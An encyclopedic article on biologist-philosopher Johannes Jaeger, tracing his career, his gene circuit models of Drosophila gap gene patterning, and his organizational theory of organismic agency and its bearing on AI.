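# Johannes Jaeger: From Gap Genes in Fly Embryos to the Philosophy of Organismic Agency

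## Training and posts, from Switzerland to Vienna

Johannes Jaeger is a Swiss biologist and philosopher of biology, born in Chur in 1973. He also spells his name Jäger and goes by Yogi. He trained as a fruit fly (*Drosophila*) geneticist and spent about fifteen years measuring and modelling how genes lay out the body of the fly embryo. Since his laboratory closed in 2015, he has worked on conceptual questions in biology, above all what it means to call an organism an agent, something that pursues its own goals.

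That question led him to AI. In *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, Jaeger (2023) compared living systems with algorithms and concluded that current methods are extremely unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as able to set its own goals. He drew his arguments from biology and was surprised that the debate about AI had made so little use of them. In *Johannes Jaeger explains why we should care*, an interview on the neuroscience news site The Transmitter, he urges neuroscientists to ground agency, intelligence and consciousness in principles of life rather than in detached computations.

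Jaeger has never worked as an AI engineer. His computing experience comes from biology, where he developed methods for fitting nonlinear models to data, according to *Johannes Jäger*, his C3VOC speaker biography for a 2025 German hacker congress. His claims about AI therefore rely heavily on his account of organisms, which grew out of an unusual education.

### Basel, Dartington and New York

Jaeger studied biology at the universities of Zurich and Basel. In Basel he worked on developmental genetics with Walter Gehring, a leading researcher on the genes that control the fly's body plan. He left for a master's degree in holistic science because he was frustrated by the "over-simplistic interpretation of brilliant experiments", according to the biographical note for *Natural Philosophy for the 21st Century*, a lecture he gave in Austria in 2015.

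He took that degree at Schumacher College in Dartington, in south-west England, under Brian Goodwin, a theoretical biologist who sought the origin of biological form in the dynamics of the whole organism more than in single genes. Jaeger later described Schumacher as a little hippie college. He read much there that he drew on in his later work, including the Chilean biologist Francisco Varela, who helped develop a theory of living things as systems that produce themselves. He also encountered process philosophy there.

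Process thinking, as Jaeger uses the term, is the view that change and activity, rather than fixed things, are basic to explaining life. His usual example comes from genetics. In *BI 118 Johannes Jäger* (2021), an episode of Brain Inspired, a podcast on neuroscience and AI, he said that geneticists picture genes as things, like pearls on a string, and then say that a certain gene "does" a certain trait. The picture is static, although embryos develop, and the statement leaves out everything that happens between gene and trait. He also said that explanations in terms of things are fine in many areas of science and life, and that the difficulty is noticing where they hide a question.

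Jaeger soon became dissatisfied with theory alone and returned to experimental biology to ground the ideas in evidence. He joined John Reinitz's laboratory at Stony Brook University in New York, which combined measurement and theory. Reinitz's group studied a gene regulatory network, a set of genes whose protein products switch one another on and off. Each gene in such a network responds to several others, so the behavior of the whole is hard to predict by intuition.

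The group therefore treated the network as a dynamical system, a mathematical model in which fixed rules determine how a state changes over time. For a gene network, the state is the set of protein concentrations in the embryo at a given moment, and the rules are equations for how fast each concentration rises or falls. Reinitz's approach was distinctive because he tied these equations to measurements from real embryos, so Jaeger's dissertation covered quantitative microscopy, computer processing of the images and modelling of the network. Jaeger was first author of a 2004 paper on the fly embryo in *Nature*, with eleven co-authors including Reinitz, and received his doctorate in genetics in 2005.

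Jaeger traced his later move into philosophy to his time as a doctoral student. He told Brain Inspired that he had read philosophy since high school, though without understanding much of it, and that trouble with publishing gave this interest a direction. The field was hostile to modelling studies at the time, and reviewers criticised his group's methods but "didn't get the questions that we were asking". This led him to wonder what kinds of questions scientists ask.

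This is a recollection from one side of the dispute, some fifteen years after the event. It also seems too neat, because dissatisfaction with how geneticists interpreted their results had already led Jaeger to Goodwin. He says that he meandered and that much of what mattered came by luck.

### Cambridge, Barcelona and Berlin

After his doctorate, Jaeger moved to the University Museum of Zoology in Cambridge as a postdoctoral researcher in the laboratory of Michael Akam, a zoologist who studies how insect development evolves. In 2008 he became an independent group leader at the Centre for Genomic Regulation (CRG), a research institute in Barcelona. He stayed until 2015, according to CRG's alumni record, *Johannes (Yogi) Jäger*.

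The Barcelona group applied the methods from New York to evolutionary biology. It compared several species of fly to find out how a network of genes changes over evolutionary time, and whether the way the network works makes some changes more likely than others. The research combined genetic and molecular experiments with computer simulation and mathematical analysis. To explain the general problem to lay readers, Jaeger asked why no vertebrate has ever had arms, legs and wings together, as angels do, when an extra pair of limbs would surely be useful and insects do very well with six legs and wings. He thought that natural selection could explain many of the gaps in the range of living forms, but that explaining others required looking at how bodies grow.

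He wrote this for his 2014/15 fellowship at the Wissenschaftskolleg zu Berlin, an institute for advanced study that gives scholars a year away from their ordinary duties. While still attached to the CRG, he went there to work on mathematical and conceptual tools for analysing his group's models. The year also revived his philosophical interests in the process view and in scientific perspectivism, which holds that scientific knowledge is always from some standpoint.

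Jaeger gave a colloquium titled "The Process View of Life" in Berlin on 11 November 2014, and its abstract appears in Wissenschaftskolleg zu Berlin's *Johannes Jäger, Ph.D*. He proposed treating genes as causal nodes within the regulatory structure of development rather than as "autonomous agents", which was the prevailing view. He presented this as both a philosophical position, in which process is more fundamental than substance, and a practical research strategy based on dynamical systems theory. He evidently saw the two as complementary at the time, but he later came to think that dynamical models are themselves too static for a process thinker. That change of mind underlies his theory of agency.

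His group in Barcelona closed in 2015, and he did not go back to running a laboratory. By 2021 he spoke of an "irreversible" turn away from empirical science, but he still calls his work biology. In *How you think about minds influences how you view the world*, a podcast interview by Matthew Sheffield, he described it as biology done with philosophical methods.

### The Konrad Lorenz Institute

Jaeger's next post was at the Konrad Lorenz Institute for Evolution and Cognition Research (KLI) in Klosterneuburg, just outside Vienna. The KLI is a small private centre for theoretical biology, focused on evolution, development and cognition. It has no laboratories like the one Jaeger had left. It offers biologists, philosophers and historians of science fellowships lasting from a few weeks to two years, holds workshops, and publishes the journal *Biological Theory* and a book series.

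The institute grew out of seminars that Konrad Lorenz, the Austrian founder of the study of animal behaviour, began in the mid-1970s with Rupert Riedl and Erhard Oeser. As Lorenz grew less mobile, the seminars moved from the University of Vienna to his family home in Altenberg. After Lorenz died in 1989, Peter and Traudl Engelhorn, who had occasionally attended, set up a foundation to pay for further seminars and an institute. It opened in 1990, according to the KLI's own history, and moved from the Lorenz house to a renovated landmark building in Klosterneuburg in 2014.

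In November of that year the scientific director, the Belgian philosopher Werner Callebaut, died unexpectedly at 62. The KLI's report for 2014 describes a deep void at the institute after his death. Callebaut had also edited *Biological Theory*. Stuart Newman soon succeeded him as editor, but the directorship stayed vacant until Jaeger took it up on 1 September 2015. Gerd Müller, the institute's president, wrote in the KLI's report for 2015 that Jaeger's work on gene regulation, mathematical biology and philosophical issues made him the ideal candidate.

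Six weeks into the job, on 13 October 2015, he gave a colloquium at the institute titled "Natural Philosophy for the 21st Century". In the abstract he mostly attacked the way universities and funders run science. Academia, Jaeger wrote, had become a large industrial operation with a business model taken from the free market. It tried to maximise efficiency and productivity through competition and control, and measured its success by counting grants, papers, citations and patents. Science was more productive than ever by those counts, but he thought that "something is terribly wrong".

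Jaeger argued that in a system built on measurement, nobody notices what cannot be measured, so researchers in a hurry to publish produce masses of inconsequential information and overlook insights that do not fit into a sound bite. Such a system also changes which problems they choose. Its ideal academic is "a highly efficient robot" who takes on solvable problems and can say in advance, month by month, what he will discover. Jaeger granted that this vision is pragmatic, but he argued that it sacrifices academic freedom and diversity, both of ideas and of the people who get to contribute. In his view, small independent institutes such as the KLI could preserve another way of working.

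The abstract contains no data, and its central claim would be difficult to test because overlooked insights leave little record. Jaeger also had a stake in the conclusion, as the new head of the kind of institute he recommended. The KLI itself counted output to some extent, and its report for that year credits its 15 fellows and visitors with 33 original papers and 36 presentations at international meetings. But six years later Jaeger was still saying that pressure to produce keeps young biologists away from conceptual questions, because such questions do little for a career.

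The KLI mattered to Jaeger's own work mainly because of the people he met. He said in 2021 that working scientists seldom get to know philosophers of science, and at the institute he was suddenly among them. Through the KLI he got to know Alvaro Moreno and Matteo Mossio, whose account of how organisms maintain themselves became one of the main sources for his own theory. James DiFrisco, a philosopher with a new doctorate on process and levels of organization, arrived as a fellow in October 2015 and was still writing with Jaeger ten years later. Jaeger's earlier research also continued for a while. Berta Verd, who had analysed the fly's gene network mathematically in Barcelona and Berlin, came in November 2015 to finish her thesis.

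Jaeger left in 2017. The KLI's report for that year lists Müller as interim scientific director. Jaeger has said only that he did not stay very long, "for various reasons".

### Dresden, Stellenbosch, Paris and Vienna

Since then he has held no conventional permanent academic post and has moved between fellowships, teaching and project funding. According to the FEBS Network profile *Johannes Jaeger*, he was a visiting scientist at the Center for Systems Biology Dresden in 2017/18. He spent four months there with the group of Pavel Tomancak, a biologist he already knew well. The host institute MPI-CBG's announcement, *What distinguishes living from non-living organisms?*, describes a conceptual project on how organisms are organized and what it would take to understand one satisfactorily. It already lists his home institution as the Complexity Science Hub (CSH) in Vienna, which studies complex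 systems.

In the first half of 2020 he was a fellow of the Stellenbosch Institute for Advanced Study (STIAS) in South Africa, where he worked with others on a book. The project summary in STIAS's *Johannes Jäger* opens with the complaint that biologists have largely stopped caring about life itself.

Jaeger then became a fellow of the Centre de Recherches Interdisciplinaires in Paris, and in 2020/21 he held the Jean d'Alembert research chair, which the Paris Institute for Advanced Study awards together with the Université Paris-Saclay. His subject was open science, the movement to make research more transparent, collaborative and easier for outsiders to join. According to IEA de Paris' *Johannes Jaeger*, he wanted to give the movement a philosophical foundation and to find out how far anyone can plan or predict scientific innovation. He took up the criticism from his KLI lecture and proposed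 replacing the hyper-competitive model of science with a collaborative one. He planned to look for the points at which institutions could bring about this change.

By then he was also teaching freelance. He offered research institutes an introduction to the philosophy of science for working researchers, and a course on the philosophy of creativity with the Parisian artist Sépànd Danesh. A longer lecture course, "Beyond Networks: The Evolution of Living Systems", went on YouTube as some 48 videos of about half an hour each. It reached people well outside the biology classes he had made it for. The host of Brain Inspired, who mostly interviews neuroscientists, found it while searching for material on biological autonomy and invited him on the show because of it.

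Jaeger's largest project of these years was "Pushing the Boundaries: Agency, Evolution and the Dynamic Emergence of Expanding Possibilities" at the University of Vienna, where he had long been a guest lecturer. It ran from 1 December 2022 to 30 August 2025, according to the University of Vienna's *Johannes Jäger, MSc PhD*. He led it with Tarja Knuuttila, a philosopher of science who works on scientific modelling. The John Templeton Foundation, an American charity that supports research on purpose, religion and other large questions, funded the project.

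The project began with a limitation of ordinary models. The modeller fixes the rules in advance, and those rules determine every state the system could ever reach. John Templeton Foundation's *Pushing the Boundaries* contrasts this with organisms, ecologies and economies, whose members help make the rules they follow and so keep expanding what is possible. The team wanted to find out whether an expanding range of possibilities can be formalized, what agency contributes to evolutionary innovation, and how far such systems can be modelled and predicted at all. It promised conceptual foundations, a new modelling paradigm for a "science of purpose" and a book for general readers.

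The grant's stated ambitions were very large. The publications that the University of Vienna lists for Jaeger from 2022 to 2025 are mostly conceptual. They include chapters on organismic agency, a critique of a theory about the origin of complex molecules, and the papers that made him known in debates on AI. He worked on those papers partly with people from other fields, such as the cognitive scientist John Vervaeke and the philosopher of biology Denis Walsh. He and Knuuttila also spoke together in October 2023 on how cognition is distributed between the biological and the artificial.

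With the project over, his remaining institutional tie is to the Complexity Science Hub. The notes to *BI 241 Johannes Jaeger*, a Brain Inspired episode of 1 July 2026, describe him as associate faculty there and as a freelance researcher, philosopher and educator. He runs workshops on creativity and on philosophy for scientists, mentors, and belongs to The ZoNE, an art and science collective he co-founded. He is also writing a book, *Beyond the Age of Machines*, and posts it on his website, Expanding Possibilities, as he writes.

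## How gap genes pattern the fly embryo

The positions of a fly's body segments become fixed between one and a half and three hours after egg laying, well before any segment is visible. At that stage the embryo has no separate cells, and its nuclei divide in a shared cytoplasm. After nine divisions the nuclei form a single layer at the surface, and membranes grow between them only after the thirteenth. All the nuclei carry the same genes, so something must cause a nucleus near the middle to switch on different genes from one near the tail. Jaeger's laboratory work tried to explain how this happens.

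In *The gap gene network*, Jaeger (2010) described a hierarchy of genes that divides the embryo into smaller and smaller regions. The mother deposits gene products in the egg, and these form gradients from head to tail. The gradients regulate the gap genes, which are active in broad bands 10 to 20 nuclei wide. Gap genes regulate the pair-rule genes, which are active in seven or eight stripes, each about four nuclei wide. The pair-rule genes set up 14 narrower stripes where other genes are active, and these stripes mark where the segments will form.

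Gap genes are named after the gap in the body that appears when one of them is mutated. An embryo without a working *Krüppel* gene, for example, lacks the thorax and the front of the abdomen. Four gap genes pattern the trunk: *hunchback*, *Krüppel*, *knirps* and *giant*. From the middle of the embryo to the tail, they are expressed in bands in the order *Krüppel*, *knirps*, *giant*, *hunchback*. Biologists give positions as a percentage of the embryo's length, measured from the head end.

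### Thresholds in a gradient

The older explanation of the bands is based on Bicoid, a maternal protein whose concentration falls exponentially from head to tail. Driever and Nüsslein-Volhard (1988) changed the amount and distribution of *bicoid* RNA in the egg. Raising the Bicoid level moved the structures of the front half towards the tail, and lowering it moved them towards the head. They concluded that Bicoid determines positions in the front half of the embryo on its own.

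This fitted a general model that Lewis Wolpert had proposed in 1968 and illustrated with the French flag. In his model, a gene switches on wherever the concentration of a substance exceeds a fixed threshold, so two thresholds produce three zones. If the concentration at distance $x$ from the head is $c_0 e^{-x/\ell}$, where $\ell$ is the decay length, a gene with threshold $T$ has its boundary at $x = \ell \ln(c_0/T)$. Doubling the amount of Bicoid should therefore move every boundary toward the tail by $\ell \ln 2$. If $\ell$ were 20% of the embryo's length, for example, each boundary would move by about 14% of that length.

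Experiments in Thomas Gregor's laboratory at Princeton supported half of this prediction. According to *Dynamic interpretation of maternal inputs by the Drosophila segmentation gene network*, when the dose of *bicoid* changed, gap gene boundaries first appeared where the threshold model predicted, then moved part of the way back to their normal positions. This correction depended on other maternal factors and on interactions within the network. Thresholds therefore explain how the pattern starts but not how it develops. In his review, Jaeger called the threshold framework "dominant (but inaccurate)".

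### The gene circuit method

Jaeger used gene circuits, the differential equations that Reinitz's group fitted to measurements, to study how the gap genes interact. *Gene Circuit Analysis of the Terminal Gap Gene huckebein* (Ashyraliyev, Siggens and colleagues, 2009) describes the procedure in detail.

Researchers first measure protein concentrations in the embryo. They stain embryos with fluorescent antibodies that each bind to one protein, scan them under a microscope and compute each protein's average concentration in every nucleus. They then sort the embryos into time classes of about seven minutes and average the measurements within each class. Most of the averages in the 2009 data combine measurements from 9 to 62 embryos.

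The second step is to write one equation for each gene in each nucleus:

$$\frac{dg_i^a}{dt} = R^a\,\phi(u_i^a) + D^a\,(g_{i-1}^a + g_{i+1}^a - 2g_i^a) - \lambda^a g_i^a$$

The left side is the rate at which the concentration $g_i^a$ of protein $a$ changes in nucleus $i$ over time $t$. The three terms on the right stand for production, diffusion and decay.

- $R^a$ is the maximum production rate of protein $a$.
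- $D^a$ is its diffusion rate between neighbouring nuclei, numbered $i-1$ and $i+1$. It depends on the distance between nuclei, which halves when they divide.
- $\lambda^a$ is its decay rate.
- $\phi$ is an S-shaped function, $\phi(u) = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{u}{\sqrt{u^2+1}} + 1\right)$, which rises from 0 (gene off) to 1 (gene fully on).

The quantity $u_i^a$ is the total regulatory input to gene $a$ in nucleus $i$:

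$$u_i^a = \sum_b W^{ba} g_i^b + \sum_m E^{ma} g_i^m + h^a$$

Here $b$ runs over the four gap genes and $m$ over outside regulators such as Bicoid, whose measured concentrations $g_i^m$ go into the model as data. The weight $W^{ba}$ is the effect of gap protein $b$ on gene $a$, $E^{ma}$ is the effect of outside regulator $m$ on gene $a$, and $h^a$ is the gene's activity when none of these proteins is present.

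In the third step, a computer solves the equations with arbitrary starting values for the parameters, compares the result with the measurements, changes the values and tries again until the fit stops improving. The last step is to read the network from the fitted weights. A positive weight means that one gene activates another, a negative weight means repression, and a weight near zero means no interaction.

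The method's main attraction is that the modeller does not have to decide in advance which gene regulates which. But it assumes that regulatory inputs add up, and that each regulator has the same kind of effect on a given target regardless of what else is present.

### Bands that move

The 2004 *Nature* paper applied this method to the gap genes and reported that the bands in the rear half of the embryo shift substantially towards the head after they first appear. In the fitted circuits, asymmetric repression between neighbours caused the shift. *Hunchback* represses *giant*, whose band is the next one towards the head. In the same way, *giant* represses *knirps*, and *knirps* represses *Krüppel*. Repression in the opposite direction is weak or absent.

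The early circuits held Bicoid constant over time, so a weakening Bicoid gradient, which would also move threshold boundaries towards the head, could not have caused the shifts in the model. The shifts did not require gap proteins to diffuse either.

A band of protein can move along a row of nuclei without anything travelling, as an example with illustrative numbers shows. Five nuclei sit in a row, with nucleus 1 nearest the head, and each starts with 100 units of Krüppel protein. Knirps protein starts at 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40 units in nuclei 1 to 5, a difference that the maternal gradients might produce, and rises by 2 units a minute in each. Krüppel is produced at 10 units a minute and decays at a rate of 0.1 per minute, so its level holds steady at 100. Once Knirps reaches 40 units in a nucleus, it shuts off Krüppel production there, and the remaining Krüppel halves about every seven minutes.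 In this example, Krüppel has no effect on *knirps*.

In nucleus 3, Knirps reaches 40 units after 10 minutes. It overtakes the falling Krüppel level after about 16 minutes, and by 25 minutes the nucleus contains 70 units of Knirps and 22 of Krüppel. It has passed from one gap gene to the next. The other nuclei do the same at different times, as their Krüppel levels show:

| Minutes | Nucleus 1 (head side) | Nucleus 2 | Nucleus 3 | Nucleus 4 | Nucleus 5 (tail side) |
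|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 61 | 37 |
| 15 | 100 | 100 | 61 | 37 | 22 |
| 20 | 100 | 61 | 37 | 22 | 14 |
| 25 | 61 | 37 | 22 | 14 | 8 |

The edge of the Krüppel band, defined as the point where the Krüppel level drops below 50 units, moves one nucleus towards the head every five minutes, although the nuclei stay in place and no protein passes between them. If Krüppel repressed *knirps* as strongly as Knirps represses *Krüppel*, it could keep Knirps levels low wherever Krüppel was clearly more abundant, and the edge could stay in place.

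In Wolpert's model, a gradient first provides information about position, and the nuclei then respond to it. The 2004 paper concluded that these two steps are not separate if the responding genes go on moving the boundaries.

### What starts the shifts, and what stops them

The chain of repression begins with the *hunchback* band near the tail, and the rear edge of that band also moves forward. Earlier circuits failed to reproduce this movement. Ashyraliyev and colleagues suspected that *huckebein*, a gene active at both ends of the embryo, was responsible. They raised antibodies to measure the distribution of its protein, then added the protein to the model as an outside regulator. The new circuits reproduced the movement because Huckebein repressed *hunchback* at the tail end. Ashyraliyev and colleagues found no other essential role for *huckebein* in the gap gene pattern.

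The circuits also reproduced embryos lacking *huckebein* or the related gene *tailless*. Previously published circuits had not reproduced any such null mutants correctly. This mattered because a model fitted to normal embryos could match them for the wrong reasons. The antibody left background staining in the middle of the embryo, and when processing the data, the team made a judgement to set the protein's level there to zero because no earlier study had found it in that region.

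The early circuits also used simplified maternal gradients, although the real gradients fade while the gap bands form. In *Dynamic Maternal Gradients Control Timing and Shift-Rates for Drosophila Gap Gene Expression*, Verd, Crombach and Jaeger (2017) fitted circuits with gradients that changed as measured, then simulated the embryo with and without the fading. The fading progressively slowed the shifts in the rear, and without it the bands did not settle in the right places. In the front, it limited peak protein levels and made the boundaries smoother.

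Verd and colleagues, in *A damped oscillator imposes temporal order on posterior gap gene expression* (2018), described the movement of the boundaries mathematically. Behind the 52% position, the protein concentrations in each nucleus follow a curved path towards a single resting state, like a swing losing height. This path takes the nucleus through the gap genes in a fixed order. In front of 52%, each nucleus settles towards one of several possible resting states, and the boundaries stay still.

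### A second fly and three modules

Jaeger's Barcelona group compared the fruit fly with other species, including the scuttle fly *Megaselia abdita*, in which the maternal source of Bicoid extends over a larger area. For *Quantitative system drift compensates for altered maternal inputs* (2015), the group used RNA interference, which reduces the product of a chosen gene, to knock down gap genes one at a time and measured how far the boundaries of the others moved. The group concluded that changes in the strength of interactions, rather than a new set of interactions, make up for the different maternal input.

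In *Modularity, criticality, and evolvability of a developmental gene regulatory network*, Verd, Monk and Jaeger (2019) took up a puzzle that this raised. In the fruit fly, more Bicoid should push the border between still and moving bands towards the tail. *Megaselia* presumably has a more extensive Bicoid gradient, yet its border lies nearer the head, at about 40% of the embryo's length instead of 52%.

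They worked with a circuit without diffusion, in which each nucleus is a separate system with only four variables, one per protein. Its possible states are much easier to analyse than those of a circuit with diffusion, where four proteins in 41 nuclei form one system with 164 variables. The team removed one gap gene at a time from the model and recorded where this made no significant difference. *Knirps* was dispensable between 35% and 47%, *giant* between 49% and 59%, and *hunchback* between 61% and 75%.

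That left three genes at work in each region, and the three subnetworks had the same wiring. Two of the genes strongly repress each other, which tends to produce a stable switch. Weaker repression runs in a loop through all three, which tends to produce oscillation. Biologists call this combination an AC/DC circuit, after alternating and direct current. Because the subnetworks share genes, they don't appear as separate parts in a wiring diagram. The team called them dynamical modules because they differ in what they do.

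Only the middle module lies close to a tipping point, where its boundaries switch from still to moving. In the model, this happens where Bicoid drops below about 15 units. Bicoid levels normally vary by about 15% between embryos, enough to change the outcome only between positions 51% and 53%. Changing how strongly Krüppel represses *hunchback* has a much larger effect. As the team increased this repression, the border between still and moving boundaries shifted towards the head and eventually left the middle module. To bring it as far forward as in *Megaselia*, they had to strengthen at least one more interaction in the front module.

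This explains how the same pattern can be stable within a species and still evolve easily, because the changes occur in different places. For *Megaselia*, however, this is a prediction, because the team's models of that species were not good enough for a direct comparison. In the fruit fly, the rear module no longer reproduces the full circuit accurately behind 63%, possibly because a fourth module overlaps it there.

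### Rival models and uncertain parameters

In *The Drosophila Gap Gene Network Is Composed of Two Parallel Toggle Switches*, Papatsenko and Levine (2011) offered a simpler account. In a toggle switch, two genes repress each other, and the more strongly expressed one stays on. One switch consists of *hunchback* and *knirps*, the other of *Krüppel* and *giant*. The maternal gradients determine which gene in each pair stays on.

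Jaeger's group accepted these two pairs as the source of the bands' basic order. Verd and colleagues objected in 2019 that explanations built from small wiring patterns had consistently failed to account for how the whole system behaves over time. Two toggles can keep bands apart, but the weaker, one-sided repression between overlapping bands moves them. Papatsenko and Levine's description also includes evidence that Hunchback both activates and represses *Krüppel*, and a gene circuit cannot represent both effects with a single fitted weight.

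Another challenge came from *Pre-Steady-State Decoding of the Bicoid Morphogen Gradient* (2007), which proposed that nuclei respond to the Bicoid gradient before it reaches its final shape. According to the paper, the gap gene model reproduced normal embryos but failed when the dose of *bicoid* changed. This is a serious criticism because altered doses are the classic test of theories about Bicoid.

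A good fit also does not prove that the fitted weights and other parameters have their true values. A circuit with four gap genes and four outside regulators has 48 adjustable numbers if all are left free: 32 weights and four each of $h$, $R$, $D$ and $\lambda$. Some can compensate for others. For example, doubling both production and decay leaves a protein's final level unchanged and alters only how fast the nucleus reaches it.

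Jaeger and his co-authors worked on this problem for years. In *Reverse Engineering the Gap Gene Network of Drosophila melanogaster* (2006), Perkins, Jaeger and colleagues developed a much faster fitting method and applied it to smooth gene circuits and logical on/off rules. Ashyraliyev and colleagues calculated confidence intervals and accepted an interaction as well determined only if the whole interval fell within a single category (activation, repression or no effect). They also gave more weight to data points that varied little between embryos, which made the results more consistent. They acknowledged that some parameters in such models always remain undetermined.

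The 2017 study is an example of the problem. When Verd and colleagues set diffusion to zero in the best three of 100 circuits fitted with diffusion, the pattern broke down badly. Circuits fitted without diffusion from the start worked well. The team attributed the failure to numerical rather than biological causes, which is plausible, but the conclusion about diffusion therefore rests on refitted models. The sign of a strong interaction that also appears in mutants is much more reliable than the exact value of any one weight.

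### Information at one moment

Petkova, Tkačik and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Decoding of Cellular Identities in a Genetic Network*, approached the embryo without modelling the network at all. They asked how accurately one could infer a nucleus's position from its four gap protein levels at a single moment. In 38 normal embryos, 40 to 44 minutes into the fourteenth cycle, they measured the average levels at each position and how the levels varied together. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each position $x$ for a given set of levels $g$:

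$$P(x \mid g) = \frac{P(g \mid x)\,P(x)}{Z}$$

$P(g \mid x)$ is the measured chance of finding the protein levels $g$ at position $x$, $P(x)$ is the same for all positions, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. With all four proteins, the error in position was about 1% of the embryo's length. Reducing the levels to on or off made positions ambiguous even in normal embryos.

To test whether embryos use this information, the team studied mutants lacking one or two of the three maternal systems. For each point in a mutant, they calculated which position in a normal embryo the protein levels corresponded to, and predicted a pair-rule stripe wherever the normal embryo has one. In embryos without *bicoid*, for instance, the method predicted a copy of the seventh stripe at about 23%, close to the head, and one appeared there. Across six kinds of mutant, nearly all of 70 stripes lay where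 predicted, within the variation between embryos. Three predicted stripes were missing and three unpredicted ones appeared.

The team fitted no parameters to the mutants and knew of no network model that had predicted mutants in comparable quantitative detail. On this test the method clearly outperforms gene circuits. Its success also weakens the idea that an embryo needs a record of past gap protein levels to place its stripes. But the method starts from the measured protein levels and doesn't explain how the network produces them. Using the same 40-to-44-minute data, the team also predicted how the stripes shift as gap protein levels change, including that the seventh stripe moves about 6% of the embryo's length in 20 minutes.

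Jaeger and Verd (2020), in *Dynamic positional information*, responded by separating two meanings of "positional information". The first is Shannon information, which measures how much the protein levels reduce uncertainty about position. The second, which they call "general relativistic", is a metric for assessing what a pattern-forming mechanism produces. They argue that the two "do not compete" and work best together. This division is reasonable, but it concedes a good deal, because it does not challenge Petkova's precision result and limits the case for dynamics to how the pattern arises and evolves.

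Researchers are still discussing how well 1% precision distinguishes individual cells. *Finding the last bits of positional information* (2023) points out that it does not quite give every cell its own identity. The arithmetic supports this. About 60 cells lie along the central 80% of the embryo, so neighbours are 1.3% of the embryo's length apart. If errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1%, about half the cells would appear closer to a neighbour's position than to their own. That precision provides about 4.3 bits of Shannon information, while telling 60 cells apart takes 5.9. *Neighborhood-informed positional information for precise cell identity specification* (2026) suggests neighbouring cells as one source of the missing information, since estimates of position improve when they include those cells' protein levels.

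Two other papers from 2026 bear on what the network contributes. *From the possible to the optimal* used gradient descent, a standard optimisation method, to design four-gene networks that carry as much positional information as possible. These networks carried about 4.4 bits on average, against 4.2 in the fly, so the real network appears to be close to the best such designs achieve. *Maternal patterning in early Drosophila embryos* examined embryos in which Bicoid was the only source of positional information. Boundaries still formed between 27% and 67%, and their positions varied about as much as in normal embryos, even though several gap genes were missing. The data were too limited to measure precision thoroughly, but they suggest that Bicoid can do more directly than one would expect from Jaeger's account.

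Evidence from beetles supports Jaeger's emphasis on timing. The flour beetle *Tribolium* forms most of its segments one after another as the embryo grows, and its gap genes switch on in sequence. *Spatiotemporal analysis of genetic perturbations reveals a genetic cascade* (2026) investigates how such embryos turn a sequence in time into an order in space, and what stops the moving bands of gene expression.

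## From models of gene networks to a theory of agency

In the gene circuit models from Jaeger's laboratory years, protein concentrations change while the equations that govern them stay the same. The rate at which Krüppel protein decays, for example, is a fixed number. In the embryo, this rate depends on enzymes that break down proteins, and the embryo has to make those enzymes too. Leaving this out matters little over the short time in which the segments form, but it matters much more over a lifetime, because the parts that regulate an organism wear out and the organism has to replace them.

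Jaeger told Brain Inspired that he used to say his group studied processes, then realised that its methods still treated the organism as a fixed network. In a 2024 book chapter on evolution, he described the same limitation using the physicist Lee Smolin's phrase "physics in a box", where the box is the set of states that the modeller fixes in advance. Jaeger still considers such models powerful for studying processes such as the patterning of an embryo, but he thinks they fail for whole cells and organisms, which keep rebuilding the structure that the equations describe.

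To find an alternative, he returned to Varela, whom he had read as a master's student. The central concept of Varela and his fellow Chilean Humberto Maturana was autopoiesis, or self-manufacture, which means that an organism continually produces and assembles its own parts, including its boundary. Robert Rosen, an American theoretical biologist, developed a related idea mathematically and claimed that no algorithm could fully capture such a system. Jaeger's most direct source is the organizational account of Alvaro Moreno and Matteo Mossio, whom he met through the KLI. They built on Varela's work and explained agency by how an organism's parts depend on one another.

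### From a candle flame to a goal

The theory begins with physics. A living thing stays far from equilibrium, the state in which its flows of energy and matter would stop. To do this, it must take in energy and materials from outside. Candle flames and hurricanes do the same, so this condition alone does not distinguish living things from nonliving ones.

Organisms also contain constraints, which channel processes and stay unchanged while those processes run. For example, an enzyme speeds up a particular chemical reaction without being altered by it, and blood vessels direct the flow of blood. Constraints narrow what can happen, and building them takes energy.

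They also wear out. A cell must keep replacing its enzymes. To do this it needs ribosomes, the structures that assemble proteins, and it needs enzymes to make ribosomes. When each constraint in a system depends on others in the system and also helps produce others, the system has organizational closure. A candle flame lacks this closure because it does not make its own wick, although it does melt the wax that feeds it.

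An organism must maintain closure throughout its life, even as its materials and structure change. Jaeger calls this organizational continuity, a concept he takes from James DiFrisco and Mossio. It extends across generations, since an egg cell is a product of the mother's organization and the starting point of the offspring's.

If an organism stops maintaining itself, it dies, so some outcomes are good or bad for it regardless of what any observer wants. Jaeger treats staying alive as the first goal of every organism. He argues that this goal is the organism's own because it arises from the organism's organization. Organismic agency is the capacity to set such goals and pursue them through action. It requires no awareness, so bacteria have it too. Jaeger allows for exceptions to the goal of staying alive, such as organisms that sacrifice themselves, and explains most of these exceptions by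 the benefit to the organism's relatives.

This last step is the most open to dispute. Closure explains why an organism's activities tend to keep it going, but a critic can accept this and still deny that the organism has a goal. Jaeger uses the word on the grounds that the activities exist because earlier activities of the same kind kept the organism alive. This does distinguish an organism from a candle flame, but it gives "goal" a much weaker meaning than the word has when applied to people.

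### Hofmeyr's model of the cell

Jannie Hofmeyr, a South African biochemist, revised Rosen's mathematics so that its terms correspond to processes in a real cell. Jaeger uses Hofmeyr's model as his main example of closure. It has three processes, each of which depends on the others:

| Process | What it provides | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Synthesis | Lipids, nucleotides and chains of amino acids | Working enzymes and raw materials |
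| Internal milieu | Conditions in which proteins fold and parts assemble | Control over what enters and leaves the cell |
| Membrane transport | Nutrients, removal of waste and a stable salt balance | An assembled membrane and folded transport proteins |

Some proteins pump salt out of the cell. A gene specifies the order of a pump's amino acids, and the cell links them into a chain. The chain becomes a working pump only when it folds, a physical process that requires the right conditions inside the cell. Once in the membrane, the pump helps maintain those conditions, so the next chains can fold. If the pumps fail, the conditions change and new proteins may misfold, including enzymes the cell needs to make more proteins.

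Hofmeyr calls this a fabrication-assembly system, because the cell both makes its parts and puts them together. The internal milieu belongs to the cell as a whole, so no single molecule or group of molecules is responsible for it. The model also allows each part to vary in form while the circle stays closed. Rosen's version had no clear place for such variation, which evolution requires.

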